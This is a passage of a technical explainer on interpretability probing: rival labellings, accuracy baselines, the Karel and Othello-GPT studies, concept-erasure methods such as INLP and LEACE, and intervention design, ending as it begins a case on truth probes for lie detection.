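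A gap in accuracy between the two probes is evidence about the network only if the labels themselves don't cause it. The rival rule should be about as complex as the target, because a rule that takes more steps to work out is harder for any probe. For example, a probe trained on "living" would easily beat one trained on "living, unless the picture shows an odd number of legs".

The two labellings should also be equally easy to guess. If 90% of the pictures show living things and 50% show small things, a probe that has learned nothing can score 90% on one labelling and 50% on the other. Chance levels are easy to get wrong. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, tested whether a language model's activations reveal how a path it did not choose would continue. The test used pairs of worlds, with B the correct answer in one and C in the other, and counted a pair as a success only if the decoder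 got both right. A decoder that always gives opposite answers to the two worlds succeeds half the time without any information, rather than the 25% of the time expected from two independent guesses. Sion noticed this in simulations and switched to accuracy on single worlds, where chance is 50%. The decoder scored 52.1%, which was not significantly above chance.

The input should also be equally useful for predicting both labellings. Activations preserve much of the input, so a probe may be able to reconstruct a label that the network never computed. In an earlier experiment by Sion, a decoder could identify the unchosen path by elimination once it had identified the chosen one.

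A useful check on all of this is to fit both probes again without the trained network, for instance on a plain encoding of the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the score that simple inputs allow the floor and the score that the full input allows the ceiling. Garg then measures how much of the distance between them a probe covers:

*U* = (*R* − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Here *R* is the probe's score. Suppose the target probe scores 80% with a floor of 70%, the rival probe scores 60% with a floor of 40%, and both ceilings are 100%. The target probe scores 20 points higher, but both scores are a third of the way from floor to ceiling.

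Garg found a real case of this in a network trained to combine the results of several studies. On a new kind of data, a probe's *R*² (the share of a quantity's variation that it predicts) fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while *U* rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82. The probe's *R*² fell because the new data contained less information, and the network's representation was no worse.

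### A robot with swapped commands

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, used alternative labellings to check whether a probe was itself computing what it appeared to find in the network. They trained a language model with 350 million parameters on programs in a cut-down version of Karel, a teaching language whose commands steer a robot around a grid. Each training example had five pairs of grids, showing the world before and after a program ran, followed by the program. The examples did not include the states in between. By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new tasks.

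Jin and Rinard stored the model's activations as it generated each program. They trained probes to predict the robot's state after each command: the direction it faced, its position relative to the start, and whether an obstacle stood in front of it. They scored the probes by the geometric mean of the three accuracies.

A good score would not prove that the model tracks the robot. On what Jin and Rinard call the syntactic record hypothesis, the activations contain only a list of the inputs and the commands so far, and the probe learns from its training labels what the commands do. Random labels can't test this, because they leave no rule for the probe to learn. So Jin and Rinard changed what the commands mean, reran every program from the same starting grids, and trained new probes on the new states:

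| Command | Original meaning | "Flip" | "Adversarial" |
|---|---|---|---|
| pickMarker | pick up a marker | pick up a marker | turn right |
| putMarker | put down a marker | put down a marker | turn left |
| turnRight | turn right | turn left | move forward |
| turnLeft | turn left | turn right | turn right |
| move | move forward | move forward | turn left |

Both alternatives only reassign actions that already exist in the language, and commands still combine in the same way. If the activations were just a record, Jin and Rinard argue, a probe should learn the new meanings about as well as the old ones. It did not. These are the scores for the current state, in percent:

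| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The gap between original and flip also grew as the model learned to write correct programs. For the linear probe, the share of correct programs accounted for 87% of the variation in the gap over the second half of training.

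The comparison exposed a false alarm as well. Early in training, when the model wrote only a few repetitive programs, the probes scored high on the original labels, but they scored equally high on flip. (At one point the model answered every task with nine pickMarker commands. Without any turns, the original and flip labels are identical, so a tie was certain.)

The grids in the training data rule out a world with left and right swapped, so nobody suspected the model of representing one. The flipped labels only measure what a probe can learn on its own. But some rival rules would fit the training data. In *Latent Causal Probing* (2024), Jin and Rinard imagine a program that tells a robot to put down a marker and then turn right. Under the rival rules, the robot jumps to a random square at the first of these commands. At the second, it jumps back, puts down the marker and turns. The final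 grid is the same as under the usual rules, and only the hidden state between the two commands differs. If the training set contained only that program, training could not exclude the rival rules. Labels for the intermediate state could still show whether the activations fit the usual rules better.

### Are the alternatives as easy to probe?

*Latent Causal Probing* also gives a formal condition for a fair rival. Let acc(*M*, *M*′) be a probe's expected accuracy when the network trained on rules *M* and the probe on rules *M*′. The rival rules *M*′ are a valid baseline for the target rules *M* if

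acc(*M*′, *M*′) ≥ acc(*M*, *M*) and acc(*M*, *M*′) ≥ acc(*M*′, *M*)

So the rival must be at least as easy to probe as the target, both when the network and the probe share their rules and when they don't. If the experiment then finds that acc(*M*, *M*) is greater than acc(*M*, *M*′), the second condition implies that acc(*M*, *M*) is also greater than acc(*M*′, *M*). The original labels are therefore easier to read from this network than from one trained on the rival rules, and this difference must come from what the network learned. The researcher can get this result without training a second network, but then has to argue that the two conditions hold, because both refer to that network.

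A training set written under the flip rules is the ordinary training set with the names "turnRight" and "turnLeft" exchanged. If programs use both turns equally often, the two sets differ only in these arbitrary names, so both conditions hold as equalities for flip. The flip labels are also exactly as easy to guess as the original ones.

The adversarial rules have no such symmetry. Two of the five original commands, those for markers, never change anything that the probes predict. Under the adversarial rules every command turns or moves the robot, and four of the five turn it. Suppose all five commands are equally likely, and a probe can read the robot's starting direction but nothing about the program. Its best guess at the current direction is then right this often:

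| Commands so far | Original or flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 44% | 36% |
| 3 | 36% | 30% |
| 4 | 32% | 28% |

Jin and Rinard don't report chance levels for the three labellings, so some of the linear probe's 10-point adversarial gap may come from some labels being easier to guess. They do note that the adversarial labels were often easier early in training, which they attribute to the programs the model happened to be writing.

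### Help from the prompt

Another asymmetry is that each prompt includes a grid showing where the robot ends up under the original rules, but none showing where it would end up under the flip or adversarial rules. A probe could work backwards from a record of that grid to the original states, so the original labels could be easier to predict even if the model kept nothing but that record.

In an appendix, Jin and Rinard replaced the output grids with empty ones and fed the model randomly generated programs instead of letting it write its own. The scores for the current state were:

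| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54.6 | 54.2 | 47.6 |
| One hidden layer | 62.3 | 62.3 | 50.2 |
| Two hidden layers | 63.8 | 63.7 | 51.3 |

The flip gap almost disappears. The scores are lower because the "current" state includes the effect of the next command, which the model hasn't yet received and can't predict in a random program. For the state one command earlier, the probe with one hidden layer still scored 79.8 on the original labels, and its flip gap was 0.3 points, compared with 1.9 in the main experiment.

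This doesn't prove that the output grids produced the earlier gap, because the programs changed at the same time. Blanking the grids but keeping the programs the model had written would separate the two causes. Empty output grids are also unlike anything in the training data, and may have disrupted the model. Jin and Rinard point out that the linear probe's flip gap was tiny but grew steadily as the model improved.

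The adversarial gap remains, at 7.0 to 12.5 points. In Jin and Rinard's breakdown for the linear probe and the state one command earlier, it comes mostly from direction. At a depth of four commands, the gap was 20 points for direction, 5 for position and about zero for obstacles. Guessing explains only a few of those 20 points. But direction is also easier to work out from a list of commands when most of them don't change it, so a probe that computed the states itself might still do better on the original labels. Measuring how much better would require fitting the same probes to a plain list of starting grids and commands.

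Flip is the fairer rival, and it gives almost no gap once the output grids are removed. The rival that still gives a large gap is harder for reasons unrelated to the model. Flip may also be too easy for a probe to learn. The original and flipped robots face the same way after an even number of turns and opposite ways after an odd number, and a probe can learn to convert one direction into the other. We would therefore expect a small flip gap even from a model that does track the robot. The Karel study is some evidence against a pure record, but less than its main results suggest.

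### Black or mine?

Both labellings were serious candidates for Othello-GPT. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was then illegal only 0.01% of the time. They labelled each square black, white or empty, as a spectator would. Their best linear probe was wrong on 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% error rate of a linear probe on a network with random weights. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong on only 1.7%, compared with 25.4% on the random network. They concluded that the board representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

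The other labelling came from looking at single neurons. Nanda noticed that some of them fired on every other move. One responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 when black was to move, and to the reverse when white was to move. The neuron made sense if the network divided discs into "mine" and "theirs". Nanda and colleagues then trained probes on those labels and compared accuracies, in percent:

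| Probe | Labels | Lowest layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 62.2 | 75.0 |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 63.4 | 98.7 |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 90.9 | 99.6 |

Guessing can't explain the gap of almost 25 points between the linear probes. Always choosing the most common colour for each square at each move number is right 61.8% of the time. This figure is the same for both labellings, because you can work out whose turn it is from the move number (ignoring the rare turns when a player has to pass).

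About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would score 53 + 47/2 = 76.5%. The linear probe for black and white did no better, at 75%, so it had found the discs but apparently learned almost nothing about their colour.

### Why the linear probe failed

Write each fact about an occupied square as +1 or −1. Let *b* be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Let *t* be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Let *m* be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it doesn't. Then

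*b* = *m* × *t*

| To move | *t* | Owner | *m* | Colour | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +1 | mine | +1 | black | +1 |
| Black | +1 | theirs | −1 | white | −1 |
| White | −1 | mine | +1 | white | −1 |
| White | −1 | theirs | −1 | black | +1 |

Suppose the activation has one entry for *m* and one for *t*. A linear probe for colour computes α*m* + β*t* + γ, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black rows require α + β + γ > 0 and −α − β + γ > 0, and adding these gives γ > 0. The two white rows require −α + β + γ < 0 and α − β + γ < 0, and adding these gives γ < 0, so no weights satisfy all four conditions.

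If the four cases are equally common, neither *m* nor *t* is correlated with *b*. Logistic regression then sets both weights to zero, and the probe predicts the colour no better than chance.

A probe with a hidden layer needs only two hidden units to compute *b*, because *b* = |*m* + *t*| − 1. The non-linear probes' high accuracy therefore didn't require a non-linear representation of the board. Nanda suspected that these probes combined ownership and turn in roughly this way.

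Since *t* × *t* = 1, the formula can also be written as *m* = *b* × *t*, so it gives no reason to think the network stores ownership rather than colour. If the network had stored colour and turn, a linear probe would have read colour well and failed on ownership. Only the measured accuracies show which of the two it stores.

These accuracies distinguish the labellings only because the data include both players' turns. *b* equals *m* when black is to move and −*m* when white is to move, where the colour probe is just the ownership probe with its sign reversed. Using only one player's turns would therefore give two equally accurate probes.

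Comparing probe weights across the two players' turns does help. Nanda trained one colour probe on black's turns and another on white's. If the network stored colour, the two probes should have pointed in about the same direction. They pointed in almost exactly opposite directions, as one would expect if the network stored ownership.

The flip labels in the Karel study have a similar structure. If the robot has turned from north to east, the flipped robot faces west. The same is true if it has turned from south to east, because south is directly opposite north. If it has turned from east to north, the flipped robot faces south. The flipped direction depends on the robot's current and starting directions together, and a linear probe may not be able to combine them. That may be why the linear probe had the largest flip gap, 5.9 points, compared with 2.3 and 1.7 for the probes with hidden layers.

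### Changing a disc inside the network

Both Othello teams also changed activations to see whether the predicted moves would change to match. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until their non-linear probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, repeated this in each later layer, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game could produce.

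The experiment's success is good evidence that the network uses the information, but it could not show that "black" was the wrong description. The turn is fixed in any single position, so making a disc black is the same change as making it "mine" (or "theirs"). The paper reporting the experiment still described the representation as non-linear.

Nanda and colleagues used a simpler intervention, adding one vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at each layer. It changed a disc's owner about as well as the older method did, and it was better at removing a disc, leaving 0.02 errors against the older method's 0.11. The simpler method is also more informative about the labelling. The test positions presumably include both players' turns. If so, one fixed "mine" vector worked for both, whereas a "black" vector would have to reverse direction at every move.

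### Later work on Othello-GPT

The ownership result has held up. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), from another group, reports almost identical accuracies, rising from 90.8% to 99.5% over eight layers, and finds that a linear probe succeeds even on a network with a single layer. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) accepts the ownership probes and uses them to check descriptions of what individual neurons respond to. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats Othello-GPT as the best-known evidence that a language model can represent the world behind its data. It also raises the worry that the original non-linear probes may have computed the board themselves, as Jin and Rinard did about their own probes.

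One baseline in the comparison looks wrong. Nanda and colleagues report that a linear probe on a randomly initialised network scored 34–37%. Always answering "empty" would score about 53%, so a properly fitted probe should have done at least that well. Li and colleagues' linear probes for colour scored 71–73% on a random network.

*MetaOthello* (2026) applies the rival rules to the game itself instead of to the probe's labels. It varies how moves change the board, so the same sequence of moves leads to different boards under different rules. Networks trained on these variants could provide the accuracies that Jin and Rinard's conditions require and that the Karel study lacked.

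### Reading a gap and reading a tie

An accuracy gap is evidence that probes of this kind can read one labelling more easily than the other from these activations. The size of the gap can depend on the kind of probe. Linear probes read ownership with 99.6% accuracy and colour with 75.0%. A non-linear probe read colour with 98.7% accuracy, so two non-linear probes would have shown little or no gap.

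Nanda and colleagues give an example in which the result depends on the choice of probe. Suppose a network computes the gravitational force between two objects, and one of its neurons holds the squared distance between them. A linear probe can read the squared distance perfectly but the distance itself only roughly, even though each quantity determines the other and the neuron therefore contains the same information about both. One could call this a linear representation of squared distance or a non-linear representation of distance, and Nanda and colleagues suggest that which description is more natural may be subjective.

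There is still a reason to care about linear readout, because the next layer could pick up such a quantity with a single weighted sum. Whether it does so is a separate question. (Whether the simpler description is also more likely to be the true one is a philosophical matter.)

The comparison also covers only the labellings that someone tried. If nobody had thought of ownership, colour would have looked like the best available description of Othello-GPT's board. A higher score for one labelling also doesn't rule out that the network represents other concepts. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe can tell which discs the latest move flipped, with an F1 score (a measure that balances missed discs against false alarms) of up to 97%. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) notes that linear probes measure how accessible a feature is but don't separate overlapping features.

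A tie can have several causes, and most of them suggest a further test:

| Why two probes may tie | What to try |
|---|---|
| The labels are identical, or exact opposites, on these inputs | Add inputs that break the pattern, such as positions with the other player to move |
| The probe can convert one concept into the other | Use a weaker probe, or compare description lengths |
| The probe works out both labels from a record of the input | Fit the same probes to the input alone |
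| Both scores are at chance level | Check a different layer, or use a stronger probe |
| The activations contain both concepts separately | Edit inputs to change one concept at a time, and check that only its own probe's score moves |

If the labels are identical on every possible input, none of these tests can help.

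## Testing which concept the network uses

A probe only reads activations, so even one that clearly tracks "living" and not "small" doesn't show whether later layers use that information to produce the output. To find out, a researcher has to change an activation while the network is running and see what happens to the output.

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, works out what such an experiment would have to show. She cuts the network in two at the probed activation. The upstream system is all the layers that turn the input into the activation *h*, and the downstream system is all the layers that turn *h* into the output. She then gives three criteria for saying that activations represent a property *Z*:

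- Information: the activations carry information about *Z*.
- Use: the network uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activation for a particular input can be wrong about *Z*.

A successful probe is enough to meet the first criterion. The third is included because people want to explain a network's failures as well as its successes, and a network can fail by getting a property of the input wrong. Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a complete definition.

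### Changing one thing in an activation

An ideal test of use would make the activation less informative about *Z* without changing any other information in it. Both conditions are hard to check because nobody knows how the downstream system extracts information from an activation. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for that system. A probe qualifies if it predicts its property well and the downstream system could plausibly extract the property in the same way. She suggests, for example, that qualifying probes should be linear and no larger than necessary.

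Write *a*(*h*) for the altered activation. Harding states three conditions:

- Ablate: every qualifying probe *g* for *Z* becomes less certain, so *H*(*g*(*a*(*h*))) > *H*(*g*(*h*)), where *H* is the entropy of the probe's predicted probabilities.
- Control: every qualifying probe *k* for any other property keeps its predictions, so KL(*k*(*h*) ‖ *k*(*a*(*h*))) ≈ 0.
- Modify: every qualifying probe *g* for *Z* moves towards a chosen answer *q*, so KL(*q* ‖ *g*(*a*(*h*))) < KL(*q* ‖ *g*(*h*)).

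An ablate intervention meets the ablate and control conditions. A modify intervention meets the modify and control conditions, and it is also a correct intervention if *q* is the true label. The network uses its information about *Z* on a given input if an ablate intervention makes the output worse in a way that losing *Z* would explain. The activation misrepresents *Z* if a correct intervention makes the output better in a way that *Z* would explain.

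No experiment can meet these conditions exactly, because nobody can train every qualifying probe for every property. Harding proposes training several probes per property and treating them as a sample. She also mentions Tucker and colleagues' method of blanking out random entries of the activation while training a probe. The probe then has to learn every place where the information occurs, so a single probe can replace many.

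### Deleting a direction

Amnesic probing, a method from Elazar and colleagues, is a rough version of the ablate intervention. It deletes whatever a linear probe uses to predict a concept, then checks whether the network still does its job. For a probe with weights *w*, the deletion is a projection:

*h*′ = *h* − ((*w* · *h*) / (*w* · *w*)) *w*

For the six images from the start, *w* is (3, 3). For the mouse, *w* · *h* is 15 and *w* · *w* is 18, so the formula subtracts 15/18 of (3, 3), which is (2.5, 2.5).

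| Image | Activation | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | (3, 2) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Lorry | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Sparrow | (2, 3) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Bridge | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Beetle | (4, 4) | (0, 0) |
| Cathedral | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |

Each animal now has the same activation as one of the other three things, so no probe can tell the two groups apart.

One deletion is often not enough. Suppose the first probe had used only the first entry of the activation. That entry is at least 2 for the animals and at most 1 for the rest, so the probe would still have been perfect. But deleting the first entry leaves the second, which separates the groups just as well. Iterative null-space projection (INLP) therefore trains a new probe after each deletion, deletes its direction too, and stops when new probes do no better than always guessing the most common label. The combined projection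 is

*P* = *I* − (*R*₀ + … + *R*ₙ)

where *I* leaves an activation unchanged and each *R* picks out the part that one round's probe used. In the example, a second round would delete the second entry as well and leave nothing at all.

A later method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), finds the answer in one step. It relies on the fact that no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if the two classes have the same average activation. For a yes-or-no concept, LEACE computes

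*h*′ = *h* − *W*⁻¹ Π *W* (*h* − μ)

where μ is the overall average, *W* rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, and Π keeps only the part that lies along the line between the two rescaled class averages. This makes the averages equal with the smallest possible mean squared change to the activations. For the six images, LEACE deletes the same direction as before but keeps the overall average of (1.5, 1.5), so the mouse and the lorry both end up at (2, 1). The mean squared change is 5.5, compared with 10 for the simple projection.

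Elazar and colleagues compared deleting a concept's directions with deleting the same number of random directions. If deleting the concept's directions did much more damage, they concluded that the network needed the concept. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) summarises their main finding as a lack of correlation between a probe's accuracy on a property and that property's importance to the network's task. This is still the standard reason for not assuming that a network uses a property just because a probe can decode it.

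### When deletion leaves the network unharmed

A network may still use a concept even if deleting it doesn't hurt the network's performance. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) tested amnesic probing on a task where they knew which two features determine the right answer.

The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single noun phrase. "I own a dog" implies "I own an animal", but with "don't own" the implication runs the other way. The answer depends on how the two phrases are related (more general, more specific or neither) and on whether the surrounding sentence preserves or reverses the direction of the implication. Rozanova and colleagues used INLP on the last activation before the network's final classifier. These are the results for one version of the language model RoBERTa, in percent:

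| Deleted information | Probe before | Probe after | Network before | Network after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between the phrases | 80.6 | 40.2 | 79.8 | 79.9 |
| Direction of implication | 87.7 | 41.4 | 79.8 | 79.7 |
| Both features together | 64.5 | 20.5 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| The correct answer itself | 78.1 | 40.6 | 79.8 | 78.2 |

Rozanova and colleagues think it unlikely that the network learned a shortcut that doesn't involve the two features, and the last row shows that such a shortcut can't fully explain the first three rows. They altered the activation so that linear probes could no longer detect the correct answer, but the final classifier still got 78% of the answers right. The altered activation was the classifier's only input, so the information must still have been there.

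Rozanova and colleagues blame the number of dimensions. Each feature has only two or three classes, so INLP deletes few directions from a high-dimensional activation. Deleting the same number of random directions did no harm either, so the random baseline is useless here. Another possible explanation is that the final classifier reads the answer non-linearly. Harding points out that the inventors of INLP could still train a non-linear probe to predict a property after deleting it. In her terms, the deletion then fails the ablate condition because the set of qualifying probes was too narrow.

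The results also varied between models. In another version of RoBERTa, deleting the correct answer did reduce accuracy, by 16.5 points. In a version of the language model BERT whose accuracy started at only 46%, deleting both features increased it by 13.7 points.

As an alternative, Rozanova and colleagues propose "mnestic" probing, which keeps only the directions that INLP found and deletes everything else. They measure how quickly the network's accuracy recovers as each round adds a direction. They report that these results fitted the known structure of the task and distinguished better between models. Keeping a few directions is a harsher test than deleting a few, but it tests whether the information is sufficient for the network, which doesn't establish that the network normally relies on it.

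### One direction, two concepts

Even if deleting "living" works perfectly and the network's output collapses, this isn't evidence that the network uses "living" rather than "small". The two concepts have the same labels on the six images, so they have the same probe. A researcher trying to delete "small" would subtract the same numbers from the same activations and see the same collapse.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) explains a distinction from the philosophy of mind between the vehicle of a representation and its content. The vehicle is the thing inside the system, such as a direction in the activations, and the content is what it represents, such as being alive. Deleting a direction acts on the vehicle, so it can show that the network needs that direction, but the researcher still has to work out what the direction represents.

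Under Harding's definitions, an ablate intervention for "living" has to make the "living" probes less certain and leave the "small" probes unchanged. If the two concepts agree on all the inputs, the "living" probes and the "small" probes are the same, so no intervention can do both. The same is true of a modify intervention. Researchers therefore can't apply the definitions to co-extensive concepts until they find inputs on which the concepts differ.

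Concepts with different probes can still suffer from each other's deletion. Harding's main criticism of INLP is that nothing in it ensures the control condition. If the unit-length directions for two concepts have a cosine similarity of *c*, deleting the first changes the score for the second to

new second score = old second score − *c* × first score

If *c* is 0.7, which is within the range Klein found for service and food in restaurant reviews, deleting the service direction reduces a food score of 1 to 0.3 in a review that also scores 1 for service. If the service score is −1, the deletion raises the food score from 1 to 1.7. Any effect on the output could then come from either opinion. Some overlap is unavoidable when a network tracks more properties than its activations have entries, because there are too few directions at right angles to give each property its own.

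Harding adds that INLP is stronger than necessary. The ablate condition only requires the probes' predictions to become less certain, but INLP makes them as uncertain as possible. This larger change is more likely to damage something else. Williams and colleagues summarise her conclusion as being that the method fails to distinguish the hypothesised content from a confounding one.

This can happen even when the two concepts are uncorrelated. Harding imagines BERT filling the gap in "The man with the children [blank] at us", where it correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". A researcher deletes the information that "man" is singular, and the preference disappears. But the deletion may also have damaged the information about which words depend on which, and losing the information that "man" is the subject would have the same effect on the verb.

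Her remedies are mostly practical. Probes take little compute, so the researcher can monitor many other properties during the intervention and compare the changes in their scores with the changes from a random intervention of the same size. If two properties are correlated, the researcher can run the experiment on inputs that have one property but not the other.

Harding also suggests that if nobody can alter *Z* without altering a correlated property *Y*, or *Y* without *Z*, it may be "genuinely indeterminate" which of them the network represents. A failed attempt to alter them separately isn't enough to show this, because the method may be at fault, or the probes may have been fitted on data where *Y* and *Z* nearly always agree. In either case, the choice is only underdetermined, meaning that the network may represent one and not the other, but the evidence doesn't establish which.

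### Which wrong verb?

The best way to choose between the concepts is to look at which outputs change after an intervention. Harding gives an example from an anonymous reviewer. A model continues "The man with the children" with probabilities of 99% for "is" and 1% for "are". If an intervention deletes information about the subject's number, these should move to about 50% each. If the model instead switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", its output is wrong but still singular, so the intervention has changed something other than number.

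Suppose a researcher trains a probe for grammatical number on sentences in which number coincides with tense. The singular sentences are all about the present ("Now the dog …"), and the plural ones are all about the past ("Yesterday the dogs …"). The probe's direction might represent number or tense. If the activation stores the two in separate entries, the direction may also be a sum of both.

Let the number entry be −1 for singular and +1 for plural, and the tense entry −1 for present and +1 for past. Assume that a zero leaves the later layers unable to tell, and that they get anything the activation doesn't store from elsewhere. After the researcher deletes the probe's direction, the model should choose among these verbs:

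| Sentence | Normal verb | If the direction carries number | If it carries tense | If it is a sum of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now the dog … | is | is, are | is, was | is, are, was, were |
| Yesterday the dogs … | were | was, were | are, were | is, are, was, were |
| Yesterday the dog … | was | was, were | is, was | was |
| Now the dogs … | are | is, are | are, were | are |

The error rate on the original kinds of sentence cannot show whether the model has lost number or tense, because it would be wrong about half the time in either case. The two can be distinguished by which wrong verb the model chooses. "Are" after "Now the dog" means that the model has lost number but kept tense, and "was" means the reverse.

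The last two rows are conflict items, which give the best evidence that a direction mixes the concepts. "Now the dog" has the entries (−1, −1), and deleting the direction (1, 1) leaves (0, 0), so the model loses both concepts. "Yesterday the dog" has the entries (−1, 1), which are at right angles to (1, 1), so the deletion changes nothing. An intervention that badly impairs the model on ordinary sentences but not at all on conflict items therefore suggests that the probe combined two concepts that the network represents separately.

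The general procedure is:

1. Find an output that depends on the target but not on the rival, and another that depends on the rival but not on the target.
2. Collect conflict items that the network handles correctly.
3. Alter the probed direction on those items and on ordinary ones.
4. Check that the target's output changes and the rival's stays the same.
5. Repeat with random changes of the same size.

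Pushing an activation towards the opposite value is more informative than deleting a direction, because the expected result is one particular verb rather than a guess between two. The interventions that changed a disc's owner in Othello-GPT worked this way. One method is to take the activation from "Now the dogs" and insert it while the model processes "Now the dog". The phrases differ only in number, so the model should produce "are". But as Harding notes, this assumes that the network represented the number of "Now the dogs" correctly and everything else in the two phrases identically, and similar inputs don't guarantee similar representations.

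Another method is the step-by-step adjustment that Li and colleagues used on Othello-GPT. Harding suggests adding a penalty for disturbing other probes. At each step, the researcher reduces

*L* = CE(*q*, *g*(*h*′)) + Σ λ CE(*k*(*h*), *k*(*h*′))

where *h* is the original activation, *h*′ the adjusted one, *q* the desired answer, *g* the target probe and *k* each of the other probes. CE is cross-entropy, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities fits another, and each λ sets the importance of one of the other probes. For number and tense, both probes would have to come from all four kinds of sentence. Otherwise they would be the same probe, and the penalty would resist exactly the change that the first term asks for.

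Verbs make a clean example because number and tense vary independently in English. With other pairs of concepts, later layers may infer one from the other. If an intervention makes the network treat an elephant as non-living, the network may then treat it as a toy and answer that it fits in a shoebox. The answer about size would change even though the direction represented only whether something is alive. Testing thimbles as well as elephants helps, because treating a thimble as living doesn't obviously imply a different size.

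A deletion that doesn't change the output is also hard to interpret. The network may not use the direction, the deletion may have been incomplete, or later layers may contain a backup that restores the information, as Harding points out. Changing an early layer can also push the activation so far from its usual range that the output becomes strange for unrelated reasons. Harding suggests checking the effect at each following layer, by converting its activation directly into a prediction of the next word, instead of waiting for the final output.

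### Learning from the network's own mistakes

Harding's third criterion makes the network's errors useful for testing what it represents. She imagines a version of BERT that judges whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." A researcher who suspects that the model took "waltzes" for a verb can test this with a correct intervention, which moves the activation towards "noun" and keeps other properties the same. If the explanation is right, the model should then give the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical.

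That result alone would not be enough, because a push that made every sentence look more grammatical would have the same effect. The researcher should apply the same push to sentences that are ungrammatical for other reasons and check that the model still rejects them.

A model's errors can also show which concept a direction represents. Suppose the model writes "were" after "Yesterday the dog", and the probe's score puts this sentence at the plural-and-past end. If the direction represents number, the activation is wrong, and moving it to the other end should produce "was". If the direction represents tense, the activation was already right, and the same move should produce "are". The researcher doesn't have to decide beforehand whether the activation was mistaken, which was the difficulty with the misclassified cow, because "was" is the correct word and only the number reading predicts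 that the move will produce it.

Sometimes a network's errors can help show which concept it uses without any intervention, as in the test of which rule RoBERTa had learned. A network trained only on sentences where number and tense coincide will write "is" after "Yesterday the dog" if it learned only number, and "were" if it learned only tense. Williams and colleagues recommend studies like this, which look for failures in unusual cases, and argue that researchers who look inside networks too often treat behaviour as lesser evidence. Such studies can rule out a concept before anyone trains a probe, though they can't show which direction represents the concept.

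### Matching the claim to the experiment

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers often state more than their experiments support, and they use a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to sort claims by the evidence they need. Its three levels are association, intervention and counterfactual. Their main example is a language model's refusal to answer harmful requests:

| Level | Question | A claim the evidence supports | A claim it doesn't support |
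|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing this layer changes refusal on the tested prompts | This is the mechanism for refusal |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt that the model answered, what change would have made it refuse? | That change would have produced a refusal in this run | The same change works on other prompts |

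In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence. This figure is rough because language models did the labelling, starting with Claude Opus 4.5 under human supervision, and because the result depends on how one reads certain verbs. For example, Joshi and colleagues place "encodes" at the counterfactual level, but acknowledge that some authors may use it more loosely by convention.

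They may also separate the upper two levels too strictly. They say that replacing an activation doesn't answer a counterfactual question, because the researcher needs a model of the hidden factors behind the original run. But in a network without randomness, the only such factors are the input and the weights, and the researcher has both. Rerunning the same prompt with one activation changed shows exactly what the network would have produced. Counterfactual questions about a concept are still difficult, because there are many ways to make an activation "less honest", and they can have different effects.

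Rival concepts reveal a second gap, which moving up the hierarchy doesn't close. Joshi and colleagues call it an identification gap, meaning that the experiment is of the right kind but several answers fit its result. In their example, a researcher labels a feature "honesty" because it separates one set of honest texts from one set of dishonest texts. If the honest texts are also more formal, "formality" fits equally well. Joshi and colleagues recommend attaching the label to the feature and the set of contrasting texts together, since the same feature might get a different label with a different set.

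A researcher could intervene by steering the model along this feature, which means adding a multiple of its direction to the activations. If the model's answers became more honest, the researcher would know that the direction affects honesty. But it might do so by making the answers more formal, if the model had learned to associate formal writing with accuracy. To address the same problem with the feature's label, Joshi and colleagues propose using several sets of texts, including some in which honesty and formality don't go together, such as truths written in blunt slang and lies written in polished prose. To separate the two qualities in the steering experiment, the researcher would ask for casual answers, steer towards "honesty", and measure both honesty and formality. If the direction represents honesty, the answers should become more truthful and stay casual.

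## Truth and its rivals: a case worked through

A lie detector for language models would have to show what a model believes, so that researchers could compare it with what the model writes. Researchers usually start by training a probe on simple statements, half of them true and half false. They choose facts that must have appeared many times in any large model's training data, and assume that the model believes the true statements and disbelieves the false ones. Even if the probe then does well on new statements, it may still not be detecting whether the model believes them.

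The same result would fit a probe that reads any of these instead:

- The statement is true, whatever the model believes.
- The statement is likely as text, so the model gives its words a high probability.
- Most people believe it.
- A human labeller would mark it as true.
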